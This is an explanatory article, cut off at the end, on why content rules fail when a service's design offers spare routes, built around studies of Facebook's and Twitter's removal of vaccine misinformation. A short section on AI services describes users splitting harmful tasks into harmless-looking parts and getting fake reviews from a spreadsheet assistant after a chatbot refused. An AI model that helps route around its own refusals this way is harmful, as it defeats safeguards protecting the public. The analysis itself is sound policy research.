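# Why usage policies fail when the design of a service routes around them

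## What are usage policies and deployment architecture?

A usage policy is a company's set of written rules on what people may post on its service, request from it or do with it. Deployment architecture is the way the service is designed to reach people: its venues, links, ranking, accounts, interfaces, permissions and features. The two can work against each other. Suppose a social network forbids the claim that a certain vaccine causes infertility, and its moderators delete a post saying so from a campaigner's page. A member of a discussion group that the campaigner runs on the same network then pastes the claim there. Other members comment on it, and the ranking software puts it in the news feeds of many people who follow the page, even though the moderators applied the rule correctly.

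Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues (2023), in *The efficacy of Facebook’s vaccine misinformation policies and architecture*, use "system architecture" to mean the designed structure that shapes how information flows through a platform. They argue that this architecture is why overall engagement with anti-vaccine material (the number of likes, comments, shares and other reactions) did not fall when Facebook removed some anti-vaccine posts during the COVID-19 pandemic. AI companies also write usage policies, and their models also reach the public through a designed structure.

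### How a content rule works

Facebook is a useful example because its owner, Meta, publishes much about its procedures. Meta calls its rules the Community Standards. Since 2016 it has described its general approach as "remove, reduce, inform." It removes content that breaks the rules, reduces the spread of problematic content that doesn't break them, and adds context so that people can judge for themselves.

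The process starts with a definition of the violation, and some definitions are easier to apply than others. A reviewer can usually recognise adult nudity from the picture alone, but whether something is bullying often depends on how two people know each other.

The next step is detection, which works on one item at a time. In *How enforcement technology works* (2022), Meta described a machine-learning model that predicts whether a piece of content is, for instance, hate speech, and a separate system that then deletes the item, shows it to fewer people or sends it to a human reviewer. Reviewers also evaluate posts individually, each working through a queue, according to Meta's *How review teams work*. Meta may give them background when the decision depends on it, such as the history of a word that one speaker uses as a slur and another uses with pride. In *How technology detects violations*,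 updated in October 2023, Meta reported that for most categories its technology finds more than 90% of the content it acts on before anyone reports it. That figure leaves out any violations that nobody found.

The next step is the remedy. Broniatowski and colleagues distinguish hard remedies, which remove content or accounts, from soft remedies, which label content or show it to fewer people. Facebook uses both.

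A removal may also earn the person who posted the item a strike, a mark against the account. Under Meta's *Counting strikes*, every strike expires after a year, and Meta may count several removals made together as one. For most violations, it does not count strikes on posts more than 90 days old. Under Meta's *Restricting accounts*, the first strike for most violations brings only a warning, and the second to sixth temporarily remove particular features, such as posting in groups. The seventh stops the person from creating any content for one day, the eighth for three days, the ninth for seven, and the tenth and any later strikes for thirty. Meta disables accounts that keep breaking the rules after repeated warnings, and does so after one violation if it is as severe as child sexual exploitation.

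Meta also gives strikes to pages and groups. It counts violating posts by a page's or group's administrators, as well as violating member posts that a group's administrators or moderators approved. It removes pages and groups that offend repeatedly. Short of removal, it may stop recommending them, reduce their reach or require administrators to approve each post in a group. Meta therefore considers more than individual posts, but it counts only violations, so a thousand posts that each stop just short of breaking a rule lead to no strikes.

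### Where a Facebook post can travel

A Facebook page publicly represents a business, celebrity, news outlet or cause. Only its administrators may post there, though others can react and comment. A group is for discussing a shared interest, and any member may post. A page can serve as the administrator of a group, and MarTech's *Facebook lets brands, publishers connect Groups to their Pages* describes page owners posting in a linked group under the page's name. Groups may be public or private, and only members can read posts in a private group.

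Software assembles a news feed for each user. Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system* (updated in June 2026) describes the steps. The system gathers posts from the user's friends, pages and groups, leaving out those already flagged for breaking the rules. A lightweight model then picks about 500 of the most relevant posts. Other models make many predictions about each one, including how likely the user is to scroll past it rather than engage with it, and the system orders the posts by the resulting score.

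Recommendations show users content from pages and groups they do not follow. This content must meet a stricter standard. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system*, the system excludes anything that breaks either the Community Standards or a further set of Recommendation Guidelines. It ranks the rest by predicted interest, including how likely the user is to share a post or join a group. Meta's *Facebook Suggested Groups AI system* describes a related system that suggests groups to join, including private ones.

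Recommendations now make up a large part of what people see in their feeds. In the second quarter of 2026, they supplied 36.6% of non-advertisement feed views in the United States, according to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026). Friends' posts supplied 20.2%, and posts from groups people had joined supplied 14.6%.

A reshare is an existing post that a reader passes on to friends, to a group or in a private message. The reader does not have to be an administrator to do this. So even if only three people can post to a page, each reader who reshares a post may bring it to a new audience that the page's administrators did not assemble.

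### The counterparts in AI services

AI companies' written rules look similar. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, which the policy tracker ConductAtlas dates to 12 November 2026, forbids fraud, malware, weapons development and disinformation, among other things. It binds everyone who submits inputs to Anthropic's Claude models: people using its apps, developers, customers who reach Claude through cloud providers, and the end users of other companies' products that use Claude. Meta counts strikes, while Anthropic may warn a user or slow, limit, suspend or end their access. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, cover much of the same ground, and OpenAI calls them "just one way" of setting expectations within a wider set of safeguards.

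Platform moderators mostly judge content that people have already written, while an AI company can intervene as the content is being produced. It usually does this through refusals, in which the model declines a request because its training or instructions mark it as forbidden. *Preventing AI Misuse*, Clifford's guide for policymakers from the period of OpenAI's GPT-4, describes the basic technique, in which developers train an existing model further, for example on sample answers to irresponsible requests, until it declines such requests. Separate filters can screen what users type and what the model produces. A refusal by the model is therefore different from a block by a filter, and both are different from an account ban. Anthropic states that a block does not by itself indicate a violation.

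An API, or application programming interface, lets other software send requests to a model. A pharmacy chain could use one to put a model behind the help button on its website. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants Claude to behave, calls such businesses operators. Operators must accept Anthropic's usage policy. They write standing instructions that users may not be able to see, and they can loosen or tighten Claude's default behaviour within the limits Anthropic allows. Often nobody at the operator is following the conversation live, and some operators run automated processes with no human user. A user may therefore reach the model through a service designed by a different company from the one that wrote the usage policy.

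An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in many steps by using tools, accounts or other software. Anthropic holds users responsible for what their agents do through browsers and connected systems. A product surface is a feature through which people use a model, and one model can have many. Claude is available in a chat app, in a command-line tool for programmers, in a browser extension that fills in forms, and inside Slack and Excel.

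Some clauses in a usage policy govern this structure directly. OpenAI now requires prior approval for services that give third parties direct access to its models, but not for ordinary applications that use a model to run a feature. In November 2022, by contrast, it stopped asking developers to register their applications and relied on monitoring for violations instead.

### Four ways around a rule

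A rule that judges items one at a time misses harm that they cause only in combination. In a neighbourhood group, for example, one member might mention the gym a woman goes to, another her car, and a third the hour at which she walks her dog. Each post is ordinary, but a stalker who reads them all learns her routine. Network-level harm is harm that many posts, accounts or requests produce together, even though few of them break a rule on their own. In AI services it often takes the form of task decomposition, in which a user divides a harmful task into parts that each look harmless.

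Sometimes a rule works in one part of a service, but people can get the forbidden result through another. For example, a company's chatbot might decline to write fake reviews for a restaurant, while its spreadsheet assistant, running on the same model, fills a "customer comments" column with forty of them. Broniatowski and colleagues call a system flexible if people can still reach forbidden content by other paths after some are closed.

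The service can also amplify what the rule permits. For example, a fitness influencer might post a video about living on very little food, worded carefully enough to comply with the rule on eating disorders. Viewers argue in the comments and send it to friends, and the ranking software counts this activity as interest and puts the video in the feeds of teenagers who never looked for it. The rule governs only whether the video can stay up. Meta confirms the general mechanism: a post that many people have interacted with in a positive way appears higher in the feed. Meta also makes "borderline" content, which comes close to breaking a rule, less visible, but under *Types of Content We Demote* it does this for people who prefer not to see such content, so people who like the material get less protection.

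Blocked activity can also move elsewhere, which is called displacement. Suppose a social network closes a group that sells forged concert tickets. The organiser has already posted a link to a chat on a messaging service, and most of the sellers are there by evening. A person who loses access to an AI service might open a new account or turn to an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run without the developer's safeguards. Displacement depends on demand, because the sellers move only if the trade is worth the trouble, whereas a spare path exists whether or not anyone uses it. Anthropic's policy forbids using a different account to get round a ban and coordinating malicious activity across several accounts. Those clauses give the company grounds to act, but its staff or software must still detect that the accounts are linked.

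### Weak enforcement and badly drafted rules

Weak enforcement is a different failure, in which a rule covers an item but the company does not act on it. Meta illustrates the difficulty with three nearly identical images. The first contains misinformation about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar along the top. In the third, two small changes of wording make the headline true. Software can miss the screenshot if it is too cautious or delete the accurate version if it is too aggressive. Human review can also be a bottleneck, and Meta has acknowledged that its reviewers often used to spend too much time on minor or clearly permitted posts and too little on the most severe ones. Better software and better review queues help with these problems.

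A badly drafted rule does not cover everything its writers intended. If a ban on selling guns omits kits of gun parts, they can fix it by adding a line. Companies often redraft their usage policies. OpenAI's changelog, for example, lists fourteen revisions between February 2021 and October 2026.

Two tests distinguish these failures from a problem of architecture. The first is whether the harm would stop if the company immediately removed every item that broke the rule. If it would, the problem is enforcement. If it wouldn't, the second test is whether the rule could be reworded to catch the harmful items and spare most of the harmless ones. If it could, the problem is drafting. Neither change would stop the harm from the posts about the gym, the car and the dog, because no sensible rule forbids mentioning a neighbour's car, so the problem there is architecture.

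Spare paths are harder to classify. The vaccine claim in the campaigner's group breaks the same rule as the post on the page, so perfect enforcement would remove it too, and a critic could fairly call that case weak enforcement. But the structure made the copy almost effortless to produce and gave it an immediate audience, so moderators fail if they miss a single copy. They also can't reach some paths at all, such as a link to an outside website or to another company's service. The two failures therefore differ in degree, since architecture determines how good enforcement would have to be.

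Removal counts do little to show which failure is at work. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) states that between November 2025 and January 2026 the company took down more than 344,000 advertisements for "nudify" apps, which make fake nude images of people without their consent, and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies. A total that large is equally consistent with vigilant enforcement and with an advertising system that lets rejected advertisers try again. It also doesn't show how many people found such an app anyway, which would require measuring what people saw and did after the removals.

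## Did Facebook's removal of vaccine misinformation reduce engagement with it?

Facebook's removals reduced the number of antivaccine posts but did not clearly reduce engagement with them. Broniatowski and colleagues followed 316 public pages and groups about vaccines for more than two years. Antivaccine posts fell to about half the expected number on pages and about a third in groups. Engagement with antivaccine groups did not fall. For antivaccine pages, the estimate is so imprecise that engagement may have fallen a lot, stayed the same or risen a lot.

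### What Facebook removed, and when

Facebook made vaccine misinformation less visible before it began removing such posts. Under its *Combatting Vaccine Misinformation* (2019), Facebook stopped recommending pages and groups whose administrators posted this material, and ranked them lower in the news feed and in search results. When the pandemic began, it also put warnings on posts about COVID-19 that fact-checkers had rated false. According to Facebook's *An Update on Our Work to Keep People Informed and Limit Misinformation* (2020), it labelled about 40 million posts in March 2020, and 95% of the time people who saw a warning did not go on to view the content. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General (2024), which investigated how Meta described its policies to consumers, reports that in the same month Facebook began removing false claims that could contribute to imminent physical harm,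 such as claims about fake cures.

Facebook introduced its hard remedies against antivaccine material in less than three months. On 18 November 2020, it removed Stop Mandatory Vaccination, a page with more than 360,000 members. It applied its rules on QAnon, a political conspiracy theory, rather than a rule on vaccines. On 3 December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, along with accounts that repeatedly posted them. On 8 February 2021 it extended the policy to misinformation about vaccines in general.

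The soft remedies were already in force, so the study measures only what removals added to them, not the overall effect of Facebook's moderation.

### How the study estimated the effect

On 15 November 2020, the researchers searched CrowdTangle, a Facebook-owned tool that tracked interactions with public posts, for recent posts containing words such as "vaccine" and "jab". They kept the pages and groups that regularly discussed vaccination. Two researchers independently classified each page and group by its stance, and they agreed closely. This left 216 pages (114 antivaccine and 102 provaccine) and 100 groups (92 antivaccine and 8 provaccine), all in English. The researchers then collected about 710,000 posts from them, dated between 15 November 2019 and 28 February 2022.

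The first COVID-19 vaccines became available in December 2020 and gave everyone more to say about vaccination, so simply comparing the number of posts before and after the policy would be misleading. The researchers instead used a comparative interrupted time series. They fitted a model to weekly counts from the year before the policy and projected it forward to estimate what would have happened without removals. They did this for both antivaccine and provaccine pages and groups. News about vaccines should affect both, but Facebook aimed its removals at antivaccine content. If antivaccine activity departs further from its projection than provaccine activity does, the removals are therefore a more likely cause than the news.

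The model is an ARIMA (autoregressive integrated moving average) model, a common type that predicts each week's figure from the figures and forecasting errors of earlier weeks. The researchers worked with logarithms of the counts and simulated 1,000 forecasts from each model. The estimated effect is the ratio exp(*y* − *m*), where *y* is the actual average log count over the whole period after the policy and *m* is the average forecast for that period. Its 95% confidence interval runs from exp(*y* − *m* − 1.96*s*) to exp(*y* − *m* + 1.96*s*), where *s* is the standard deviation of the average forecast across the simulations. A ratio of 0.49 means 49 posts for every 100 expected from the earlier trend. If the interval includes 1, the data are compatible with no change, so the result is not statistically significant.

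Antivaccine pages had 0.49 times as many posts as expected from their trend, and provaccine pages had 0.72 times as many as expected from theirs. The researchers divided the first ratio by the second to get a relative change of 0.68.

### Posts fell, but engagement did not clearly follow

The main results are below, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Measure | Antivaccine, against its trend | Provaccine, against its trend | Antivaccine relative to provaccine |
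|---|---|---|---|
| Posts in pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.68 (0.61–0.76) |
| Posts in groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) | 0.28 (0.21–0.37) |
| Engagement in pages | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) | 0.94 (0.36–2.45) |
| Engagement in groups | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) | 1.22 (0.94–1.56) |

The fall in antivaccine posts is large and precisely estimated. By the end of the study, Facebook had also removed 65 of the 206 antivaccine pages and groups, and 15 of the 110 provaccine ones.

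Broniatowski and colleagues take the smaller fall in provaccine pages as a sign that Facebook removed some provaccine content too. The disappearance of 12 provaccine pages supports this, but weekly counts can't separate posts that Facebook deleted from posts that administrators never wrote. The study uses provaccine pages to estimate what would have happened without removals, so if Facebook removed provaccine content by mistake, the comparison hides part of the effect on antivaccine pages.

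Engagement in antivaccine groups was a third higher than the trend predicted. The rise was not significant when compared with provaccine groups, so interest in the new vaccines may account for it. A substantial fall is still unlikely, because the interval for this comparison starts at 0.94, but the comparison is limited by having only eight provaccine groups. There were far fewer posts than expected in the antivaccine groups, so those that remained drew on average about four times the expected engagement (1.33 / 0.32).

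The result for pages is much less informative. Its interval, 0.28 to 1.90, is compatible with anything from a 72% fall in engagement to a 90% rise, and a fall would have had to reach roughly 60% to be statistically significant. Lorien Abroms, one of the researchers, told the university's news service, GW Today, that "people were equally likely to engage with vaccine misinformation before and after" the removals (*Facebook's Design Makes It Unable to Control Misinformation*, 2023), but the data for pages are too imprecise to support that claim.

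Earlier versions of the analysis suggest that engagement with antivaccine pages fell and then recovered. *Evaluating the Efficacy of Facebook's Vaccine Misinformation Content Removal Policies* (2022) reports that it dropped to 23% of its earlier level and recovered over the next six months. Engagement with provaccine pages dropped almost as far, to 30%. Later that year, *Facebook's Architecture Undermines Vaccine Misinformation Removal Efforts* (Broniatowski, Gu and colleagues, 2022) applied a different statistical test to the pages and groups of the final study. It found that engagement with antivaccine pages averaged 37% below projection, which was significant under that test. Engagement returned to the projected range several times, including from August to September 2021.

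That version also reports each kind of engagement separately. On antivaccine pages, shares fell by 74%, comments by 49% and reactions such as likes by 28%. Shares bring a post new readers, so a total that counts a share the same as a like can hide a considerable loss of reach. The three versions suggest that engagement with antivaccine pages was lower for part of the period but did not stay down.

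### What the remaining posts contained

The researchers used software to sort the posts into 61 topics, and three of the researchers judged which topics Facebook's policies probably prohibited. On antivaccine pages, several of these topics took up a larger share of the discussion than the earlier trend predicted. The odds that a post concerned severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines were 1.41 times as high as predicted (1.05 to 1.90). The odds were 1.23 times as high for reports of hospitalisation and death, and 1.32 times as high for alternative medicine. Discussion of school vaccine mandates grew most, to 2.02 times the predicted odds (1.65 to 2.46), while discussion of conspiracy theories declined.

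These figures describe shares of a total that had halved. If the number of posts falls to 0.49 of trend and a topic's share grows by a factor of about 1.41, the number of posts on that topic is still only about 0.7 of trend. So a reader who opened an antivaccine page in 2021 would have found a larger share of posts making alarming claims about side effects, but probably fewer such posts in total.

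On 2 November 2023, the journal corrected one of these figures. The original paper gave the interval for hospitalisation and death as 1.80 to 1.38, but the lower limit should have been 1.09. The correction did not change any findings.

Some of the shift was inevitable, because nobody could describe a reaction to a COVID-19 vaccine before the vaccines existed. To allow for this, Broniatowski and colleagues compared the topic with its provaccine counterpart in their 2022 version. The topic grew more in antivaccine pages than in provaccine ones, by 16% on average over the whole period and by 88% between November 2020 and early July 2021, when most people were deciding whether to be vaccinated. The researchers suspect that page administrators favoured claims too new for fact-checkers to have examined. Similar topics also grew in antivaccine groups, but they grew more in provaccine groups, so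 they do not attribute that growth to Facebook's policy.

Posts in antivaccine groups also became more likely to link to websites on a published list of sites with poor records of factual reporting. The odds of such a link were 1.21 times the trend (1.02 to 1.42). In pages there was no overall change, but the odds that an engagement went to a post with such a link were 2.69 times higher (2.22 to 3.27). Links to politically partisan websites became more common in both groups and pages.

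Links to BitChute, Rumble and Gab, which present themselves as alternatives to the large platforms and remove less content, increased the most. They were 2.88 times as common in antivaccine pages after the policy as before it, and 3.41 times as common in groups. In groups, the share of engagement going to posts with these links also grew about sevenfold. However, YouTube began removing COVID-19 misinformation on 14 October 2020, and Twitter followed on 1 March 2021. Anyone whose video YouTube removed would have needed a new host regardless of Facebook's policy, so the increase can't be attributed to that policy alone.

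### Pages, groups and feeds as three layers

Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the persistent engagement to Facebook's structure, which they describe as a layered hierarchy with pages at the top, groups in the middle and users' news feeds at the bottom. They argue that each layer adds flexibility by providing alternative paths to antivaccine material.

#### Pages that link to other pages

Administrators of antivaccine pages often link to one another's pages, so their followers overlap. A person who loses one page can find others through a link on a page that is still up. The researchers mapped the links between pages to see whether the removals had cut these routes. The odds that a post linked to another antivaccine page fell to 0.30 times what the trend predicted (0.25 to 0.36), but the network did not break into separate pieces. The fall was not statistically significant when compared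 with the change on provaccine pages, for which the estimate was very imprecise.

This supports the theory less than it first appears to, because a network can stay connected through a few links that hardly anyone follows. The links between pages survived, but engagement with posts containing them fell to 0.10 of trend, and to 0.17 relative to provaccine pages (0.11 to 0.26), a significant fall.

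#### Groups that post the same link at once

Suppose someone pastes a link to a video into six groups within half a minute, and Facebook deletes the link from two of them. Members of the other four can still watch the video. The researchers looked for this kind of rapid posting by counting how often two pages or groups posted the same link within 33 seconds.

The researchers based the threshold on the timing of link sharing on Facebook in general. The gaps between successive shares of a link fitted a mixture of two patterns, a fast one averaging about 10 seconds and a slow one averaging about 227 seconds. A gap of less than 33 seconds is more likely to come from the fast pattern. If two pages or groups shared the same link within 33 seconds of each other more often than chance would explain, the researchers treated them as coordinated.

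After the policy, the odds of such near-simultaneous posting fell to 0.41 times the level projected from the earlier trend (0.37 to 0.46), and the network of coordinated pages and groups split into disconnected clusters. New groups then reconnected the clusters. In the 2022 version of their paper, Broniatowski and colleagues found that coordination had returned to its projected level by January 2022. They had no provaccine comparison for this result because provaccine groups and pages showed no coordination for several months before August 2020. Fast sharing also doesn't prove coordination, since one enthusiastic person who belongs to several groups could produce it alone. This makes little difference to whether content gets around removals, because the copies survive either way.

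#### Feeds that rank posts by reactions

Facebook reportedly scored posts for the news feed partly by multiplying the number of each kind of reaction by a weight and adding the results. In September 2020 it reduced the weight of the "angry" reaction to zero, because it associated that reaction with toxic content and misinformation. Angry reactions then no longer added to a post's score, though likes and "sad" reactions still did.

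Broniatowski and colleagues found that the odds of an angry reaction fell to 0.49 times the level expected from the trend in antivaccine pages (0.47 to 0.52) and 0.54 times in antivaccine groups (0.49 to 0.59). The odds of all other reactions rose to 1.43 times the expected level in pages and 1.30 times in groups. They conclude that antivaccine users worked around the change and that antivaccine posts became more likely to appear in people's feeds.

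The reaction counts don't establish that anyone did this on purpose. Once angry reactions stopped raising a post's score, the software would have shown fewer posts that made people angry, and angry reactions would have declined even if nobody had changed what they wrote. This can't be the whole explanation, because angry reactions in provaccine groups rose to 1.77 times the trend, though there were only eight of these groups. Facebook also changed the weight about two months before the baseline year ended, so the projection already includes some of the change's effect. The researchers had no access to anyone's feed, so they inferred what appeared there from the reactions. Of the three layers, this one has the least direct support.

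### Who was engaging, and where

Engagement doesn't measure how many people saw the posts. Many people read a claim without reacting to it, and a comment that says "this is false" counts as engagement. CrowdTangle also didn't show how many people contributed to a total. A user can react to a post only once but can comment on it many times, so a small, committed audience could generate as much engagement as a larger, more casual one did before. If that happened, the removals kept false claims away from casual readers even though total engagement hardly changed.

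The study also covers only public pages and groups. Five of the antivaccine groups in the sample became private, and others may have moved out of view. In *Researchers find evidence Facebook policy to prevent vaccine misinformation produced only temporary*, Hendrix (2022) reported on the first version of the study and quoted Mor Naaman of Cornell Tech as saying that, without data from the platform, it would be hard to tell how much activity had moved to private groups. Renée DiResta of the Stanford Internet Observatory told Hendrix that antivaccine talk was moving from dedicated groups to general right-wing ones, which a sample of groups mainly about vaccines would miss.

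An internal Facebook study from March 2021, described by Gizmodo, counted at least 913 antivaccine groups with 1.7 million users. The sample contains only 92 groups, though the two counts may use different definitions. The sample also leaves out antivaccine comments under other people's posts. Another internal report from early 2021, also described by Gizmodo, gave an initial estimate that up to 41% of comments on vaccine-related posts risked discouraging vaccination. A keyword search can also miss deliberate misspellings. PolitiFact described a wellness company's page that avoided moderation by misspelling the word "vaccine".

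The researchers looked for groups that had replaced the old ones. When they repeated their search in July 2021, they found antivaccine groups with engagement comparable to the level before the policy. Of the 69 antivaccine groups in this second sample, 47 had not been in the first, and 19 of those had no detectable posts from before the policy. This is good evidence that new groups formed, but weaker evidence that overall engagement recovered, because both times the researchers chose groups that were active on the day they searched. Groups chosen this way in July 2021 will tend to look as if they have grown, and those chosen in November 2020 will tend to fade whether or not Facebook removes anything.

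### Demand and enforcement as other explanations

People may have continued to want antivaccine material. "There's a broader ecosystem and there's demand for this content," Broniatowski said in *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook*. The researchers tested the idea with a computer simulation in which imaginary pages and groups publish posts, posts attract engagement and moderators delete some of them. When a moderator deletes a post, the lost engagement becomes unmet demand, and part of that demand shifts to the content that remains. This version matched the real figures best. The result shows that shifting demand could have produced the pattern, but it doesn't rule out other causes. The explanation also fits with the links to alternative platforms and with a separate study of increased activity on Twitter.

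Demand for antivaccine content may also have grown. The projections are based on a year when no COVID-19 vaccine was available to the public, but they cover fifteen months when governments, employers and schools argued about vaccine mandates. Without removals, engagement with antivaccine pages might have risen far above the earlier trend, in which case holding it near the trend was a partial success. The provaccine comparison corrects for this only if interest grew equally on both sides. It may not have, since many people who wanted the vaccine got it and lost interest, while opponents faced new mandates throughout 2021.

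Weak enforcement is another possibility. Three months after the February 2021 announcement, administrators and members of Facebook groups told Meta's researchers that they were still seeing claims that vaccines change people's DNA and conspiracy theories about Bill Gates and microchips. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General, which obtained this internal study, notes that Facebook's policy already covered such claims. In March 2021 the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, named twelve people as leading sources of antivaccine misinformation, all still active on at least one Meta platform. By August, Meta had removed more than three dozen pages, groups and accounts linked to them. Faster removal would presumably have reduced engagement further.

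It is hard to say how much the removals reduced engagement with misinformation, because the study classifies whole pages and groups as antivaccine and counts all engagement with them. Many of their posts broke no rule, so even perfect enforcement would have left them up. The figures therefore don't show how much of the remaining engagement was with posts that Facebook should have removed.

Meta could answer this question from its own records. CIDRAP, an infectious-disease centre at the University of Minnesota, quotes the researchers at length in its report on the study, *Facebook's policy on anti-COVID vaccine content didn't stop users from finding it*, but includes no response from the company. According to Engadget, Facebook had earlier disputed a different report on vaccine misinformation that also relied on CrowdTangle. In its August 2021 public account of its work, Meta stressed that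 it had removed more than 20 million pieces of misinformation about COVID-19 and vaccines. The D.C. Office of the Attorney General has published internal Meta studies. Meta says it produced them for colleagues who understood their limitations, and that they may lack the context needed to interpret them.

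## How does the structure of a platform keep removed content within reach?

Removed content stays within reach when people have other routes to the same material, and some structures offer many more routes than others. This theory underlies the account of Facebook as a layered hierarchy. It comes from systems engineering, where spare routes are an advantage because, for example, a long-distance telephone operator can send calls another way if a line fails. On a social network, a moderator's deletion of a page is like the failed line, and the spare routes help people who want the deleted material to reach it.

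### Counting the routes

*Flexibility, Complexity, and Controllability in Large Scale Systems* (Broniatowski and Moses, 2014) represents a system as nodes, such as people or telephone exchanges, joined by links along which something flows. It defines a system's flexibility as the number of paths from top to bottom, counting any loop only once, and then compares several standard structures.

In a tree, every node below the top has exactly one node above it, as in a company where each employee has one boss. Each bottom node has a single path from the top, so the number of paths equals the number of bottom nodes, which is the lowest possible. In a layered hierarchy, a node can have several nodes above it and can also link to others in its own layer. If a single top node sits above three layers of ten nodes, and every node links to all the nodes in the next layer down, there are 10 × 10 × 10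 = 1,000 paths from top to bottom. A tree with the same number of nodes has at most 30. An open network has no fixed top or bottom. If each of its *n* nodes links to four neighbours, the number of paths grows roughly as 4 to the power *n*. If every node links to every other, it grows faster still, as *n* factorial.

More flexibility usually means less control. Broniatowski and Moses measure control by dividing the number of paths by one plus the number of loops, because loops carry information from lower layers back to higher ones and make the lines of command less clear. Sideways links add paths quickly, but they also create loops. Broniatowski and Moses conclude in *Measuring Flexibility, Descriptive Complexity, and Rework Potential in Generic System Architectures* (2016) that no structure is best in all circumstances.

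Later studies match these structures to platforms. Reddit resembles a tree because it divides discussions into communities called subreddits, and most posts stay in the subreddit where they first appear. Facebook is the layered hierarchy. Twitter, now called X, is the open network, because any user can follow any other and retweet (repost) what they write. If the theory is right, removals should work best on Reddit, less well on Facebook and worst on Twitter.

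### A worked example

Suppose a campaign has three Facebook pages and four groups, and every page can post in every group. A message then has 3 × 4 = 12 paths from a page to a group. Moderators remove each page and each group with probability one half. The message still gets through if at least one page and at least one group survive. All three pages disappear with probability 1/8 and all four groups with probability 1/16, so the chance that some path survives is

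(1 − 1/8) × (1 − 1/16) = 105/128, or about 0.82.

With one page and one group, the chance is only 1/2 × 1/2 = 0.25. The table also includes a tree of the same seven venues, in which one page has two groups and the other two have one each.

| Arrangement | Paths | Chance that at least one path survives | Average number of surviving paths |
|---|---|---|---|
| One page, one group | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
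| Three pages, four groups, each group linked to one page | 4 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Three pages, four groups, all linked | 12 | 0.82 | 3 |

Most of the campaign's protection comes from having more venues, which raises the chance from 0.25 to 0.65 even in a tree. Linking every page to every group triples the number of paths but raises the chance only to 0.82, so counting paths overstates how much the extra links help.

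In all three arrangements, the removals destroy three quarters of the paths on average. If each path brought the same number of readers, the fully linked campaign would usually lose most of its audience and still have an 82% chance of being available somewhere. The removals would therefore look successful to a researcher who measured audience, but usually not to one who checked whether the message was still online.

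The figure of 0.82 depends above all on the assumption that each removal is independent of the others. Real removals often aren't, because an investigator who finds one page will look at the groups linked to it. If moderators were equally likely to remove every venue or none, the chance of survival would be 0.5 however many venues the campaign had. The example also assumes that every page can post in every group, which requires the cooperation of whoever runs the groups, and that enforcement is fairly lax. If moderators removed each venue with probability 0.9, the chance of survival would fall to about 0.09. On the other hand, the example leaves out the new pages and groups that real campaigns open, which would raise the chance of survival.

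### The test on Twitter

In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic*, Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues (2025) examined Twitter, the platform where, according to the theory, removals are least likely to work. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in the week of 20 December 2020. On 1 March 2021 it added a "five strikes" rule, under which an account that repeatedly posted medical misinformation received increasingly severe penalties and finally a permanent ban. It stopped enforcing its policy on 23 November 2022.

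The researchers collected tweets about COVID-19 from February 2020 to December 2022 and selected those that mentioned vaccination. They report more than 400 million tweets from more than 6.7 million accounts. Software sorted the accounts into 25 communities by who retweeted whom. Six communities were sceptical of vaccines, and the researchers paired each with a similar pro-vaccine community, such as Canadian sceptics with Canadian supporters. They compared each pair using the same method as the Facebook study.

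One of the six communities contained the most prominent American sceptics, including half of the twelve people on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's list. These accounts were the most likely targets of the policy, and they produced a smaller share of the tweets than projected. The odds that a tweet came from this community were 0.33 times the projection in the first phase and 0.78 times the projection under the five-strikes rule (95% confidence interval 0.75 to 0.82). But under the five-strikes rule, their tweets drew 1.40 times as many retweets per follower as projected.

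The other sceptical communities grew. Under the five-strikes rule, the odds that a tweet came from the Canadian sceptics were 5.31 times the projection, compared with 4.93 times for a community of sceptical doctors and 1.56 times for sceptical news accounts. Together, the sceptical communities produced about 25% of the sampled tweets before the policies began and about 60% by the end of 2022. Their tweets went from about one retweet per 500 followers to one per 200. They also linked to slightly less reliable websites, with the largest fall being 0.07 on a quality scale from 0 to 1.

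Broniatowski and colleagues attribute the continued reach of removed content to Twitter's structure. Anyone can retweet anyone, and the sceptical communities often retweeted one another and accounts on the American political right. When moderators removed material from one community, connected communities could therefore still share it. The researchers' map of retweets shows that these connections existed, but it doesn't track whether deleted claims spread through them.

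#### Why the researchers avoid causal language

As on Facebook, the comparison is fair only if other events affected sceptics and supporters equally. On Twitter, those events included the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The researchers therefore describe their results as associations and do not claim that removals caused scepticism to grow.

The researchers argue that an increase is more informative than no change. No change could mean that the study was too imprecise to detect a success, whereas an increase in the material a policy was meant to reduce suggests that the policy failed. But the increase might have been steeper without the removals. The researchers consider this implausible, because some other event would have had to coincide with the policies, affect only the sceptics, outweigh the effect of the removals and last for almost two years. The vaccine mandates of 2021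 nearly fit that description.

The rise from 25% to 60% is also a rise in share, so a 78% fall in everyone else's tweets would have produced it if the number of sceptical tweets had stayed the same. Supporters losing interest after their vaccinations could explain part of such a fall, but not the increase in retweets per follower, which doesn't depend on how much other people post.

As a check, the researchers used Twitter's own monthly counts of deleted tweets and suspended accounts to predict each community's activity in the following month. This analysis didn't rely on the pro-vaccine comparison and gave largely the same results. It also separated deletions from suspensions, and neither was associated with the intended reduction. But if scepticism was growing every month, Twitter would have had more to remove each month, and the next month would have been worse anyway. A one-month delay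 may not rule that out.

### Removals that worked

#### The 70,000 accounts

Twitter suspended President Trump on 8 January 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol. It banned about 70,000 other accounts in the same crackdown. McCabe, Ferrari and colleagues (2024) published a study of the effects in *Nature*. According to Scimex's *Mass Twitter bans after January 6 riots reduced misinformation*, they followed a panel of 599,686 American users, of whom Twitter had removed 1,361. Miller and Hendrix (2024) report in *Deplatforming Accounts After the January 6th Insurrection at the US Capitol* that the daily share of posts linking to known misinformation sites dropped sharply after the ban.

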